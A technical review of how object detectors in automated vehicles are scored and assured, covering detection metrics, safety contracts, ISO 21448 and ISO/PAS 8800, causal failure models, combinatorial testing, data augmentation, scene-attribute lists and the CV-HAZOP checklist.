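# Visual analytics, combinatorial testing and data augmentation for assuring machine-learning object detectors, and their limits

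## Object detectors and what safety assurance asks of them

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class name ("pedestrian", "car", "traffic light") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. It learns from a large set of images in which people have drawn the correct boxes, known as the ground truth. Automated vehicles use detectors to turn camera images into information that a planning or braking function can act on, and some of the mistakes detectors make in a vehicle can kill people.

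Engineers who must decide whether to trust a detector have three established ways to find and repair its weaknesses. Visual analytics displays the detector's results in interactive charts and image maps so that an analyst can spot the kinds of scene in which it fails. Combinatorial testing lists scene properties such as weather, light and distance, then checks that the test images contain every combination of values for any two or three of them. Data augmentation adds altered or synthetic images to a dataset to train or test the detector on more varied images. All three methods require a way to score the detector.

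### Scoring a detector

A detector's boxes rarely match the ground truth to the pixel, so evaluators need a rule for when a box is close enough. They usually set a threshold on intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a person is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 5,000. The detector's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels too far right and 10 too low. The overlap is 40 by 90 pixels, or 3,600, and the two boxes together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 3,600 = 6,400. The IoU is therefore 3,600 / 6,400, about 0.56. At the common threshold of 0.5, this box is a true positive, a correct detection. At 0.75, it is a false positive, a box without a matching object, and the person becomes a false negative, an object the detector missed.

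In the next example, that person is in a picture with four other pedestrians, and the detector returns five boxes. The table ranks the boxes by confidence and uses the IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Confidence | What the box covers | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | First pedestrian | True positive | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | Second pedestrian | True positive | 1.00 | 0.40 |
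| 0.80 | Poster at a bus stop | False positive | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | Third pedestrian (IoU 0.56) | True positive | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.30 | Litter bin | False positive | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Precision is the share of boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector found. If the vehicle ignores every box with a confidence below 0.5, four boxes remain. Precision is then 3/4 and recall 3/5, with two pedestrians missed. A lower cut-off lets more boxes through, which can raise recall but not lower it, and usually lowers precision.

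Average precision condenses this trade-off into one number. The evaluator goes down the ranked list, multiplies each rise in recall by the precision at that point, and adds up the results. Here that gives 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 1.00 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55. The two pedestrians the detector never found add nothing. Benchmarks compute the figure over a whole test set, then average it across classes and often across several IoU thresholds.

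### What the average hides

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians. Of these, 9,800 walk in daylight or under street lamps, and the detector finds 97% of them. The other 200 wear dark clothes on unlit roads, and it finds 40% of them. Overall recall is 9,586 out of 10,000, or 95.9%. An engineer then retrains the model. Recall rises to 98% in the large group and falls to 20% in the small one, so overall recall rises to 96.4%. Anyone who compares the two models by overall recall will choose the retrained one, even though it misses 160 of the 200 people on dark roads, up from 120.

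How misses are spread over time also matters. Suppose two detectors both have a recall of 90%, but one misses each pedestrian in every tenth frame, while the other misses the same one pedestrian in ten in every frame. Software that processes the first detector's output can fill the gaps, because a person detected a moment ago is probably still there, but it has no earlier detections to use for a pedestrian the second detector never sees. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, distinguishes these as sporadic and consecutive errors. Burton adds that false negatives can be harder to catch afterwards than false positives and can do more damage, so summary measures based on precision and recall have limited use as safety evidence.

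Data from vehicles on the road present the same problem. A common statistical model treats each detection as a coin toss with one fixed failure probability. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, argue that this single rate can mask weaknesses in particular situations, such as heavy rain. They split the operating conditions into situations (rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night give eight) and keep a separate estimate of the failure rate for each, with a measure of its remaining uncertainty. They apply this to YOLOv12, a recent detector from a widely used family, which they trained on the driving dataset BDD100K. They report that the separate estimates expose local weaknesses and gaps in the data that the pooled rate masks. The approach assumes that the failure rate is roughly constant within each situation. If people in dark clothes are only a small part of the data for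 "night, no rain, low wind", the average for that situation can also hide a weakness in detecting them.

### From a score to a safety claim

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe assurance as justifying a claim that a system will not behave in certain harmful ways, or will do so only very rarely, perhaps once in a million demands. An average precision of 0.55, or even 0.99, is not such a claim because it does not show which harm could follow from a missed detection, or how often.

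To make a claim about harm, engineers first need to define an operational design domain (ODD), the road, weather, light and traffic conditions in which the system should work. Within it, they need a requirement for each hazard and a maximum acceptable failure rate. They then need an assurance argument, or safety case, that connects the evidence to the claim and states its assumptions.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through an aviation example in which a neural network has to recognise No Entry signs in images from a camera on a taxiing aircraft, early enough to warn the crew. The hazard is that the aircraft enters a prohibited area without the crew knowing. Pilots also watch for the signs, so the safety assessment rates the loss of the warning as minor, which in civil aviation allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree,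 a diagram that traces a failure back to the component faults behind it, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to missed signs. Allowing for two signs on an average four-hour flight halves this to 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The network's performance matters only at this point. The system looks at each sign in a run of 12 images and confirms the sign if enough of them contain a detection. Suppose, for illustration, that one detection were enough and that misses were independent from image to image. A network that missed 49% of single images would meet the target, since 0.49¹² is about 2 × 10⁻⁴. But the images show the same sign in the same light from nearly the same spot, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again. In the extreme case, where the network detects a sign in all 12 images or in none, it can miss only 0.02% of images and still meet the target. The tolerable miss rate therefore depends greatly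 on how misses cluster, which overall recall does not measure.

The number of tests needed also grows quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls. To show a failure rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, a tester needs about 15,000 independent trials without a failure. For a rate below one in a million, the number is about three million. Bloomfield and Rushby note that critical computer systems typically must fail less than once in a billion demands, and that engineers can justify this bound only by combining testing with a near-complete understanding of how the system works.

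### Why the usual software checks fall short

In conventional software, that understanding comes from requirements and code. Engineers write down what each function should do and trace every requirement to the lines that implement it. They also measure structural coverage, the share of statements and branches that the tests execute, because an unexecuted branch may contain an error that the tests could not have found. Pai points out that aviation guidance for software deliberately avoids failure probabilities. It relies instead on a rigorous development process, with more rigour required where a failure would be more severe.

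A trained network doesn't fit this scheme. Nobody can write down the correct output for every possible image, so the training examples stand in for a detailed specification. No line of code deals specifically with pedestrians, either. The program is a long series of multiplications and additions using numbers learned in training. One picture of an empty road runs nearly all of it, so tests can reach 100% structural coverage without including a person.

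Burton argues that the established methods still suit the software and hardware that train and run the network, where errors such as division by zero are as harmful as in any other system, but are poorly suited to finding limitations in the trained model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby are more pessimistic. They think it is infeasible at present to understand machine-learning components as well as assurance requires, and prefer to surround them with simpler systems that guard against their errors. But they concede that a guard in a self-driving car often needs machine learning to detect other vehicles, so the guard's perception must be assured too.

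### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

A detector can miss a pedestrian even when the hardware works and the program has no bugs. The older road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, deals with hazards from malfunctions, so it does not cover this case. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, usually cited as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers risks that arise without a malfunction. It applies to functions that rely on sensors and complex algorithms to understand a situation, from driver assistance to full automation. The first edition appeared in June 2022 and is still current as of December 2026. ISO is preparing a second edition and began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, according to its project record.

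ISO (2022) uses *functional insufficiency* for a shortcoming in a system's specification or performance. A specification insufficiency lies in the requirements; if they omit an uncommon road sign, the system cannot process it properly. A performance insufficiency lies in the system's technical capability, such as the limited range of a sensor. Neither has to cause harm on its own. A *triggering condition* is the specific condition of a scenario that activates the insufficiency. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the poor accuracy of the perception, and the triggering condition is whatever circumstance led to the mistake at that moment. For the pedestrians on the unlit road, the triggering condition would be some mixture of darkness and dark clothing, and the insufficiency would be a model that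 generalises badly to such scenes, perhaps because its training data contained few of them.

The more recent document, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to the AI components of a vehicle. It is a "publicly available specification", not yet a full International Standard. Because applications vary so much and the technology changes so fast, ISO decided against detailed requirements for products or processes and concentrated on how to build an assurance argument for each project. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares the relevant standards and rates the machine-learning guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive. It lists robustness testing and data augmentation among the measures ISO/PAS 8800 recommends, but concludes that the standards together still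 do not fully cover the limitations of deep networks.

The first edition of ISO/PAS 8800, from December 2024, also remains current, though ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026 ISO registered two projects for a full International Standard in several parts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will cover definitions, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will cover general requirements. Work on a separate technical report, which the German standards institute DIN lists as *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, began only in June 2026. Manufacturers still have to do much of the work of deciding which detection metric to use and what value is good enough.

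### The safety contract

In ISO 21448, an *acceptance criterion* expresses the absence of an unreasonable level of risk, for example no more than one accident in a given number of kilometres. A *validation target* is a value that engineers can check to argue that the criterion holds, such as a given number of hours of endurance running without hazardous behaviour. Engineers must still translate these into a condition on the detector.

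Burton does this with a safety contract, which consists of assumptions and guarantees. "Detect a pedestrian in the road" is too vague to serve as a guarantee. Engineers have to settle what counts as a pedestrian, from what distance and behind how much obstruction the detector must find one, and how many misses in a row the vehicle can tolerate. Burton's own example requires that the system correctly detect each pedestrian within the critical range in any sequence of *N* images, with a true positive rate and a box position good enough to avoid a collision. The assumptions describe the circumstances in which this has to hold. In symbols:

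∀ i ∈ I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all possible inputs, A(i) means that input i meets the assumptions, M(i) is the system's output for that input, and G means that the output meets the guarantees. The contract holds if the output meets the guarantees for every input that meets the assumptions. An input outside the assumptions, such as an image from a camera covered in mud, cannot violate the contract, so assurance also requires a separate argument that the assumptions hold in operation.

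Nobody can prove this for every image that a street might produce, and no real detector would satisfy it. Burton therefore moves to a probabilistic form. Let P(i) be the probability that input i occurs in the ODD. The system is acceptably safe if

[sum of P(i) over inputs that meet A and G] ÷ [sum of P(i) over inputs that meet A] ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion, the lowest tolerable probability that the guarantees hold. Each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs, so a failure in a common situation weighs more than one in a rare situation.

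Whether a detector passes can depend on P. Suppose a detector violates its guarantee in 0.1% of ordinary scenes and 20% of rainy night scenes, and AC is 99.5%. If rainy nights make up 1% of driving, the guarantee holds with a probability of 99.7% and the detector passes. If they make up 3%, the probability falls to 99.3% and the same detector fails.

In practice, engineers estimate the failure rate by dividing the number of failures in a test set by the number of tests. Burton stresses that this treats all inputs as equally likely, which is reasonable only if the test set mirrors the mix of conditions in the ODD. On a test set with equal numbers of ordinary and rainy-night scenes, the detector above would fail about 10% of the time. Such a test set is sensible for finding weaknesses, but useless for estimating the failure rate on the road. All three methods for probing detectors have to deal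 with this conflict between the two purposes.

Weighting the results by the true frequencies would resolve it, but only some of these are known, and only roughly. Weather records, for example, give the share of rainy hours. But the contract needs the frequency of whole scenes, and even a very large fleet may record only a few cases of a person in a dark coat stepping out from behind a van on a wet, unlit road. Frequencies also differ between cities and seasons, and they drift as clothing, vehicles and street layouts change. The worst gap concerns triggering conditions that nobody has yet recognised, because nobody has been counting them. Burton concludes that any failure rate measured for such a system, however carefully, only approximates the rate it will have in operation.

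## Why detectors fail, and which causes each method addresses

To decide what to change, engineers have to trace failures to their causes, which even a well-measured failure rate does not reveal. Burton offers a causal model for this, adapted from dependability engineering, in which a fault puts a system into an erroneous state that can lead to a failure.

### From a cause to a failure

In Burton's version, a cause such as limited training data or an unsuitable architecture produces an insufficiency in the trained model. The insufficiency causes an error, meaning a wrong output, only when the input contains a triggering condition. Post-processing, the software that checks and filters the model's outputs, may catch the error. If it doesn't, and the error can lead to an unsafe action, the result is a safety-related failure.

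Suppose the recording vehicles drove mostly by day, so that only 40 of the 50,000 pedestrians in the training set are in dark clothes on an unlit road. Training fits the network to common cases, and the network gives such pedestrians low confidence scores. This is the insufficiency, and it is also present by day, when it does no harm. One night the car approaches a person in a dark coat between two distant street lamps. The detector returns a box with a confidence of 0.2, the software ignores everything below 0.5, and the person is missing from the output.

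What happens next depends on the rest of the system. Willers, Sudholt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* that tracking software can bridge a single missed frame. Here, though, it has no earlier detection to work from. A comparison with radar data might still reveal that something is there. If that also fails, the planning software treats the road as empty and the car does not brake.

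Engineers can intervene at several points along this chain, for example by recording more night drives, adding a radar check, or limiting the car's speed after dark. They can also analyse the chain forward from a suspected insufficiency to its possible harm, or backward from an observed failure to its cause. Working backward is hard because the same miss can have several causes. The people who labelled the training images may have overlooked dark figures, so that the network learned to treat them as background, or sensor noise may have pushed the score below the cut-off. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn that very different conditions can produce the same wrong output and may need different remedies.

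Burton urged the drafters of ISO/PAS 8800 to refer to a causal model of this kind. The document ISO published in 2024 has a clause on the cause-and-effect chain and classes of root cause. The safety certification company UL describes the chain as a way to find the root causes of functional insufficiencies.

### When the requirement is wrong

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, identify three sources of specification insufficiency. The description of possible inputs may be incomplete; for instance, it may omit clothing. Engineers may have translated a safety goal into the wrong measurable property. An assumption that was true at release may no longer be true.

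Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, show how easily the translation goes wrong. In the earlier example of a person 50 pixels wide and 100 high, the slightly displaced predicted box has an IoU of 0.56, which passes the usual threshold even though part of the person lies outside the box. This is dangerous if the planning software treats everything outside the box as free road. A box twice as wide and twice as high, centred on the person, covers the whole person, but its IoU is 5,000 / 20,000, or 0.25, so the evaluator counts a miss.

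Cheng and colleagues therefore call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the labelled one, and add a post-processing step that enlarges every box. In their worked example, one predicted box in the training data must be 1.9 times as wide to cover its label, and another must be 1.2 times as tall, so the software applies both factors to all boxes. They then used a theorem prover to try to prove that this protects pedestrians. Even under the very strong assumption that the detector behaves on the road exactly as it does on the training data, the proof failed until they added a claim that the labels enclose the people.

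### When the model falls short

A detector that generalises badly works on images like those in its training set but fails on unfamiliar ones, such as images of wheelchair users when the training set contained none. A detector that lacks robustness reacts strongly to small changes that leave the scene the same. For example, it may find a person in one video frame and miss them in the next, although the frames are nearly identical. The two problems can be hard to distinguish. Abrecht and colleagues include changes in weather among the triggers of brittleness, their word for poor robustness, but snow that was absent from the training data could equally be a test of generalisation.

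Detectors can also fail because of spurious correlations. Willers and colleagues stress that deep networks learn correlations between pixels and labels, not causes. If most pedestrians in the training images stand near zebra crossings, the network may learn to rely partly on the stripes. It can then report people at empty crossings and may miss people elsewhere. Abrecht and colleagues cite a network that classified a picture of a monkey as a person after researchers overlaid a guitar on it.

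Unreliable confidence is harder to notice. About 80% of the boxes with a confidence near 0.8 should be correct. If only 65% are, the scores are too high by 0.15. Average precision does not measure this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. Detectors also usually divide a total score of 1 among a fixed list of classes, so an object that belongs to none of them still receives scores that add up to 1. Willers and colleagues note that a common type of network can assign arbitrarily high probabilities to inputs far from its training data.

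The line between specification and performance insufficiencies is not firm. Burton and Herd also treat gaps in the data as a specification insufficiency, because training examples stand in for a detailed specification. The person in the dark coat could therefore count as either. For testing, the category matters less than whether anyone wrote down that the detector must handle dark clothes at night. If nobody did, tests derived from the requirements will probably omit that case.

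### Burton's failure table

Burton applies the model to a pedestrian detector and links each type of error to an insufficiency, a cause, possible measures and a metric for each measure. The rows below come from that analysis, with the metrics in brackets.

| Error | Insufficiency | Cause | Measure during development | Measure in operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Lack of generalisation | Under-specification, too little human oversight | Balanced training set (coverage of the ODD model) | n/a |
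| Wrong class | Unreliable confidence | Uncalibrated scores | Temperature scaling (remaining error and accuracy rates) | n/a |
| False negative | Lack of robustness | Sensitivity to minor changes in the input | Adversarial training (robustness to attacks and perturbations) | Robustness certificates (certifiable perturbation strength) |
| False negative | Lack of generalisation | Under-specification, too little human oversight | Balanced training set (coverage of the ODD model) | Comparison with sensor data (diagnostic coverage) |
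| False positive | Lack of generalisation | Shift in the data distribution | n/a | Out-of-distribution detection (diagnostic coverage) |

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches how often it is right. Adversarial training adds images deliberately altered to fool the network. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. Diagnostic coverage is the share of errors that a measure catches in operation. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians and a radar check catches 90% of those cases, 0.2% of pedestrians are still missed. Burton also traces some false positives to spurious correlations in the training data. The metric for this cause is conceptual disentanglement, roughly how well the network separates "pedestrian" from "zebra crossing" internally.

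The two right-hand columns matter when choosing a method. Burton notes that some false negatives may have no effective measure in operation. These have to be prevented during development, which is when engineers mainly use visual analytics, combinatorial testing and augmentation. Two of the metrics relate to these methods, since combinatorial testing measures coverage of an ODD model and adversarial training is a special form of augmentation. The last row, however, has no development measure.

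### Lists of safety concerns

Willers and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch list nine "safety concerns", which they define as underlying issues that either cause insufficiencies directly or make a system's safety hard to judge. Four match entries in Burton's analysis: data that poorly represent the real world, changes in the world over time, unreliable confidence and brittleness. The other five are incomprehensible behaviour, unknown behaviour in rare critical situations, poor separation of training and test data, dependence on label quality, and metrics that ignore safety.

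Some of these problems mainly distort what engineers see and would not make a detector miss anyone. If neighbouring frames from one video end up in both the training and test sets, the detector's score looks better than it should, but the detector gets no worse. Metrics that ignore safety can make a detector look more or less safe than it is. Willers and colleagues give the example of a car at 30 km/h whose detector misses a pedestrian 500 metres away. Counting that miss as much as one directly in front of the car makes the detector look less safe than it is, while a test set full of large, unobstructed pedestrians makes it look safer. Burton's chain, which runs from causes to failures, has no obvious place for such problems.

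Two of the four people who drew up the original list worked on the 2023 revision with two new colleagues. Abrecht and colleagues kept six of the nine concerns more or less as they were and expanded the list to fourteen. Most of the growth came from splitting the concern about unrepresentative data into four:

- nobody can specify the ODD in full detail;
- the data do not cover all of it;
- the data contain biases;
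- the data come from a different source than the images the detector will process on the road, for example another camera or a simulator.

They also added two new concerns: side effects of choices in building the model, including untested assumptions in data augmentation, and mismatches between what engineers intended, what they specified and what the network learned. Two networks with the same score can still have quite different weaknesses.

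The fourteen concerns fall into four categories: the open world, the data, the characteristics of deep networks, and analysis and evaluation. Abrecht and colleagues want the categories to help different teams divide up the work, and they accept that concerns overlap. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* finds no common taxonomy and uses five limitations, including lack of efficiency and lack of plausibility, as when a detector reports a pedestrian floating in mid-air. It also separates limitations that come from "nurture", such as biased data or poor labels, from those in the "nature" of the networks. Better data often helps with the "nurture" limitations but helps much less with the others.

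### Defect-based testing

An engineer can search for inputs that make the model fail instead of listing causes. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) takes this idea from software testing. In that field, a defect class is a recurring kind of mistake, such as division by zero, and a good test is likely to expose it.

The procedure has four steps. First, the engineer chooses a data metric or method and identifies the defect class it addresses. Second, the engineer applies it and adds images if the result falls short of the target. Third, the engineer measures the model's performance on the new images. A lower score is welcome here because it suggests that the new images expose weaknesses the old ones did not. Fourth, if needed, the engineer repeats the process with another metric.

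Sahu and Carlan tested a stop-sign recogniser using a German dataset of traffic signs. It missed 3.33% of stop signs at first, and 32.6% after they added synthetic snow, which the test conditions had lacked. They also tested a model that marks the pixels belonging to railway tracks. The test data covered 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, but the labels did not include fog. Synthetic fog cut the model's mean IoU from 57.68% to 43.87%.

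These results identify triggering conditions but don't explain why they cause failures. The stop-sign recogniser may have had too few snowy training images, or it may perform badly on any speckled image. Random noise alone reduced the track model's score to below 5%, which gives some reason to suspect a general lack of robustness. A low score also proves little if the images could never occur. On artificial images built to produce new patterns of activity inside the network, the stop-sign recogniser missed 98.33%. Sahu and Carlan say that engineers need to check whether artificially created defects are possible in the ODD.

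### What each method assumes

Visual analytics, combinatorial testing and augmentation start from different material, and each depends on a different idea of why detectors fail.

| Method | Starts from | Assumes that | If the assumption is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual analytics | Errors on labelled images | Errors cluster in groups that people can recognise | A systematic weakness looks like random error |
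| Combinatorial testing | A list of scene attributes | The list includes the relevant factors, and failures need only a few of them together | Coverage is complete, but the dangerous case is untested |
| Data augmentation | Existing labelled images | Missing variety causes the weakness, and software can supply it with correct labels | The weakness remains, or retraining adds another |

Visual analytics works backward from errors. Burton and Herd describe it as a powerful way to find parts of the input space that still need attention during development. Its weak point is that people describe a difficult scene by light, weather and the position of objects, whereas a network processes pixel values, so Willers and colleagues warn that the causes of its failures may not be intuitive. If a detector misses people because of a faint texture that no chart displays, the misses may be scattered across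 every kind of weather and clothing rather than forming a visible group. When a group does appear, it suggests a triggering condition, but an analyst who finds that most misses involve dark coats still has to work out whether the data, the labels or the camera caused them.

Combinatorial testing starts from a list of factors, so it needs no earlier failures. But the list has to be right, and each failure has to depend on only a few factors. Suppose a detector fails only when darkness, a dark coat and a wet road occur together. Three images could show a dark coat on a dark, dry road, a light coat on a dark, wet road, and a dark coat on a wet road by day. Together they include every pair of those conditions, but none triggers the failure. The method also relies on the chosen images being typical of their combination. Sahu and Carlan point out that a single image is enough to count a combination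 as covered, though another image with the same attributes may give a different result.

Data augmentation assumes that the detector fails because it has seen too few examples of some condition. If it misses people in the dark for this reason, darkened daytime images may help. The original bounding boxes remain correct as long as the person is still visible, but if the software darkens an image until the person disappears, the label trains the network to find something the image no longer contains. Pasting a pedestrian into a street scene gives an exact box, but also an unnatural outline that the network may learn to use as a cue. Burton and Herd judge that synthetic and augmented data lower the risk of labelling errors but raise the risk that the images do not match the real environment. Adding examples of one condition can also affect performance on others. According to Abrecht and colleagues,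 adversarial training may reduce accuracy on ordinary images or robustness to some other kinds of corruption.

### Causes that none of the three removes

Of the three methods, only augmentation changes the detector, and only when engineers use it for retraining. Visual analytics and combinatorial testing can show engineers where to look for problems, but someone still has to fix them, and for several causes none of the three methods provides the fix.

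A wrong requirement is the clearest case of a cause that none of these methods addresses. Abrecht and colleagues mention electric scooters, which the creators of many datasets did not anticipate and whose riders a detector would generally class as pedestrians. If the requirements and labels also class riders as pedestrians, every chart and coverage table will show this result as correct, even if the planning software then predicts that the rider will move at walking pace. More images with the same labels would only reinforce the mistake, so engineers have to change the requirement. For pedestrian recognition, Burton and Herd suggest that one option is a simpler requirement to detect all obstacles, human or not.

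A camera cannot record a child who is completely hidden behind a van. Abrecht and colleagues observe that data from a single type of sensor may not be enough for a network to learn to detect even a heavily obscured pedestrian. Visual analytics may well show that the misses involve obstructed people, but if engineers then add training images with boxes around completely hidden children, they mainly train the network to draw boxes on parked vans. A better remedy might be another sensor, a different mounting position or a lower speed.

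Some architectures cannot learn the task. Burton and Herd explain that a model too simple for its task misses relevant relations in the data, while one that is too complex fits irrelevant noise. More data may help only the complex model. If a network first shrinks each image until a distant pedestrian covers only two or three pixels, more training images will not restore the lost detail. An architecture can also be too slow, and a late detection can be as bad as a missed one. At 50 km/h, a car travels almost 3 metres during a 200-millisecond delay.

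An analyst who looks at supposed false positives may discover wrong labels by noticing that the detections are real people the labellers missed. Somebody then has to correct the labels. Augmentation alone makes the problem worse, because each mirrored or darkened copy repeats the omission.

After a detector is released, new kinds of vehicle appear, fashions change and sensors age. Testing before release cannot include objects that do not exist yet. Willers and colleagues propose that vehicles in service recognise useful new data and send it to a data centre, where engineers train and validate a new version of the network before installing it in the cars.

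## Describing road scenes with a fixed list of attributes

Combinatorial testing starts from a list of scene attributes, and engineers need the same kind of list to report results separately for rain, darkness or distance. They cannot go through every possible image, because even a small greyscale camera with 640 by 480 pixels can produce 256^307,200 different ones, a number with more than 700,000 digits. A list of attributes sorts these images into a finite number of groups.

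### Cells and constraints

An engineer might describe each pedestrian in a test set by three attributes. Engineers commonly list such attributes in a Zwicky box, or morphological box, which is a table with one row per attribute.

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Time of day (A₁) | day, night |
| Street lamps (A₂) | on, off |
| Distance to the pedestrian (A₃) | under 15 m, 15 to 40 m, over 40 m |

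Picking one value from each row gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 combinations. The engineer adds a constraint that street lamps are off by day, which removes three of them. The nine that remain are the cells of the semantic space. In general:

S = {(a₁, …, aₙ) ∈ A₁ × … × Aₙ : (a₁, …, aₙ) meets every constraint}

Each Aᵢ is a finite set of values, so S is finite. The definition also needs a map φ: I → S that assigns every input in I to exactly one cell. Three pedestrians in one picture can be at different distances, so in this example each input to φ has to be a single labelled person.

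*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes the same structure as an equivalence relation. Two situations are equivalent if they have the same value for every listed property, and each class of equivalent situations is an "abstract test case". A tester makes the test case concrete by finding or building a scene with those values.

Two images might each show a person 25 metres away on an unlit road at night, one in a dark coat and the other in a pale one. Both images belong to the cell (night, off, 15 to 40 m), and no attribute in the list distinguishes them. If the detector misses 60% of people in dark coats and 5% of people in pale ones, the miss rate for the cell depends on the share of dark coats in the test set. It is 32.5% if half the coats are dark and 10.5% if a tenth are.

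Adding coat colour to the list would separate these two images and double the number of cells to 18, but it would not separate a person standing upright from one bent over a pram. The number of cells also grows quickly as engineers add attributes. Ten attributes with four values each give more than a million.

### When a list is well defined

For a semantic space to be well defined, four things have to hold:

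- people can name each attribute;
- they can tell its values apart;
- every image has a cell;
- the list covers whatever affects the detector.

Even familiar values such as "overcast" and "rainy" need a convention before people can tell them apart. The automatic labelling prompt in *AnchorReasoning*, a 2026 driving dataset, defines "overcast" as more than 70% cloud and "rainy" as falling rain, puddles, a wet road with reflections, or wipers in use. A sunny street just after a shower therefore counts as rainy. This definition suits an engineer concerned about reflections, but not one concerned about drops on the lens.

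Images that fit none of the values are easier to deal with. The engineer can add a value such as "other", though the images in that cell may have little in common.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Wiesbrock turns it into a stopping rule, the uniformity hypothesis, under which engineers keep splitting cells until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same cell. The two coats break this rule. If the hypothesis held, engineers could replace the unknowable probability of each image with the probability P(c) of each cell c, and the overall failure rate would be the sum of P(c) × (failure rate in c). Wiesbrock proposes assigning these probabilities, but admits that engineers can hardly ever split the cells finely enough in a systematic way. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) also leaves open how fine the division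 should be.

Wiesbrock recommends modelling as finely as possible, arguing that any approximation of the real mix of situations is better than none. That seems right for estimating an average, but it is less reassuring for safety, because a large cell's failure rate can hide a rare weakness just as overall recall can.

### Zwicky boxes, ontologies and standards

Experts can fill in a Zwicky box in a meeting, and anyone can read it. However, *Description of Corner Cases in Automated Driving* (2021) points out that a box can produce odd combinations of values but cannot describe a case that depends on what happened before. For example, if a child ran behind a parked van two seconds ago, the current image shows only the van.

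An ontology is a formal model of the kinds of things in a domain, their properties and the relations between them. It can describe sequences of events as well as single moments. Engineers often arrange a driving ontology in six layers, from the road to moving objects, weather and digital information.

Wiesbrock builds a simpler set of attributes for automatic trains. A track is a list of parts, each with a length class, a curvature class and a direction of bend. A signal has a type, a state and a position relative to the track. The number of cells also grows fast here. Four length classes, four curvature classes and two directions give 32 kinds of part and over 33 million tracks of five parts.

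A conventional ontology can use constraints to exclude impossible combinations, but it cannot record that a combination is unlikely. Wiesbrock gives the example that summer is warmer than winter. Without this information, a tester who samples the cells evenly will get as many hot winter days as cold ones.

Existing standards provide a vocabulary for describing road scenes. ISO 34503, from 2023, is a taxonomy for describing operational design domains. ASAM OpenODD, from an industry association for simulation and test formats, is meant to make such descriptions machine-readable. According to *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026), the established taxonomies divide a domain into stationary elements such as road type, transient ones such as weather and light, and moving ones such as pedestrians.

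The taxonomy combines part of ISO 34503 with concepts from the development of automated vehicles. It has 232 concepts: 96 for scenery, 55 for road markings, 27 for signs, 12 for weather and 42 for conditions that can impair perception, such as a sign that is hard to read. Most test sets have far less detailed labels. But such a taxonomy is meant to define where a vehicle may drive, and it can do this well without including the coats that a particular detector has trouble with.

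### The CV-HAZOP checklist

Experts can ask what might go wrong between the scene and the computer's answer, instead of asking what a road contains. Chemical engineers developed hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) for this kind of question, and Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues (2015) applied it to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*.

They first modelled how information travels. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches a camera, and an algorithm then processes the image. They divided this chain into seven parts, with 52 parameters in total. They then applied 17 guide words, short prompts for imagining a deviation, to each parameter. Seven of the guide words, including "no", "more" and "part of", are standard in any HAZOP. The other ten, such as "behind" and "faster", concern space and time.

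| Part | Parameter | Guide word | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | Objects are overexposed |
| Object | Texture | No | Software cannot match points between two images |
| Several objects | Positions | Spatially periodic | Software confuses one object with another |
| Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | Details disappear in a dark image |

The 52 parameters and 17 guide words give 884 combinations. Some make no sense, while others suggest several hazards. For example, in an annotated copy of the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, "more" applied to the number of light sources leads to both an overexposed image and a scene with too few shadows, which can confuse algorithms that rely on shadows. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts spent a year on the analysis, which produced 947 entries. The list had grown to more than 1,000 entries by 2023 (Zendel,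 *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*).

The team tried the checklist on stereo vision, in which software estimates distance by matching points between the images from two cameras. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task. They then looked for these hazards in three well-known datasets and found 34 in the 2006 Middlebury set and 57 in the 2014 Middlebury set. KITTI, which contains street scenes, had the most, with 76, or about a quarter of the relevant hazards.

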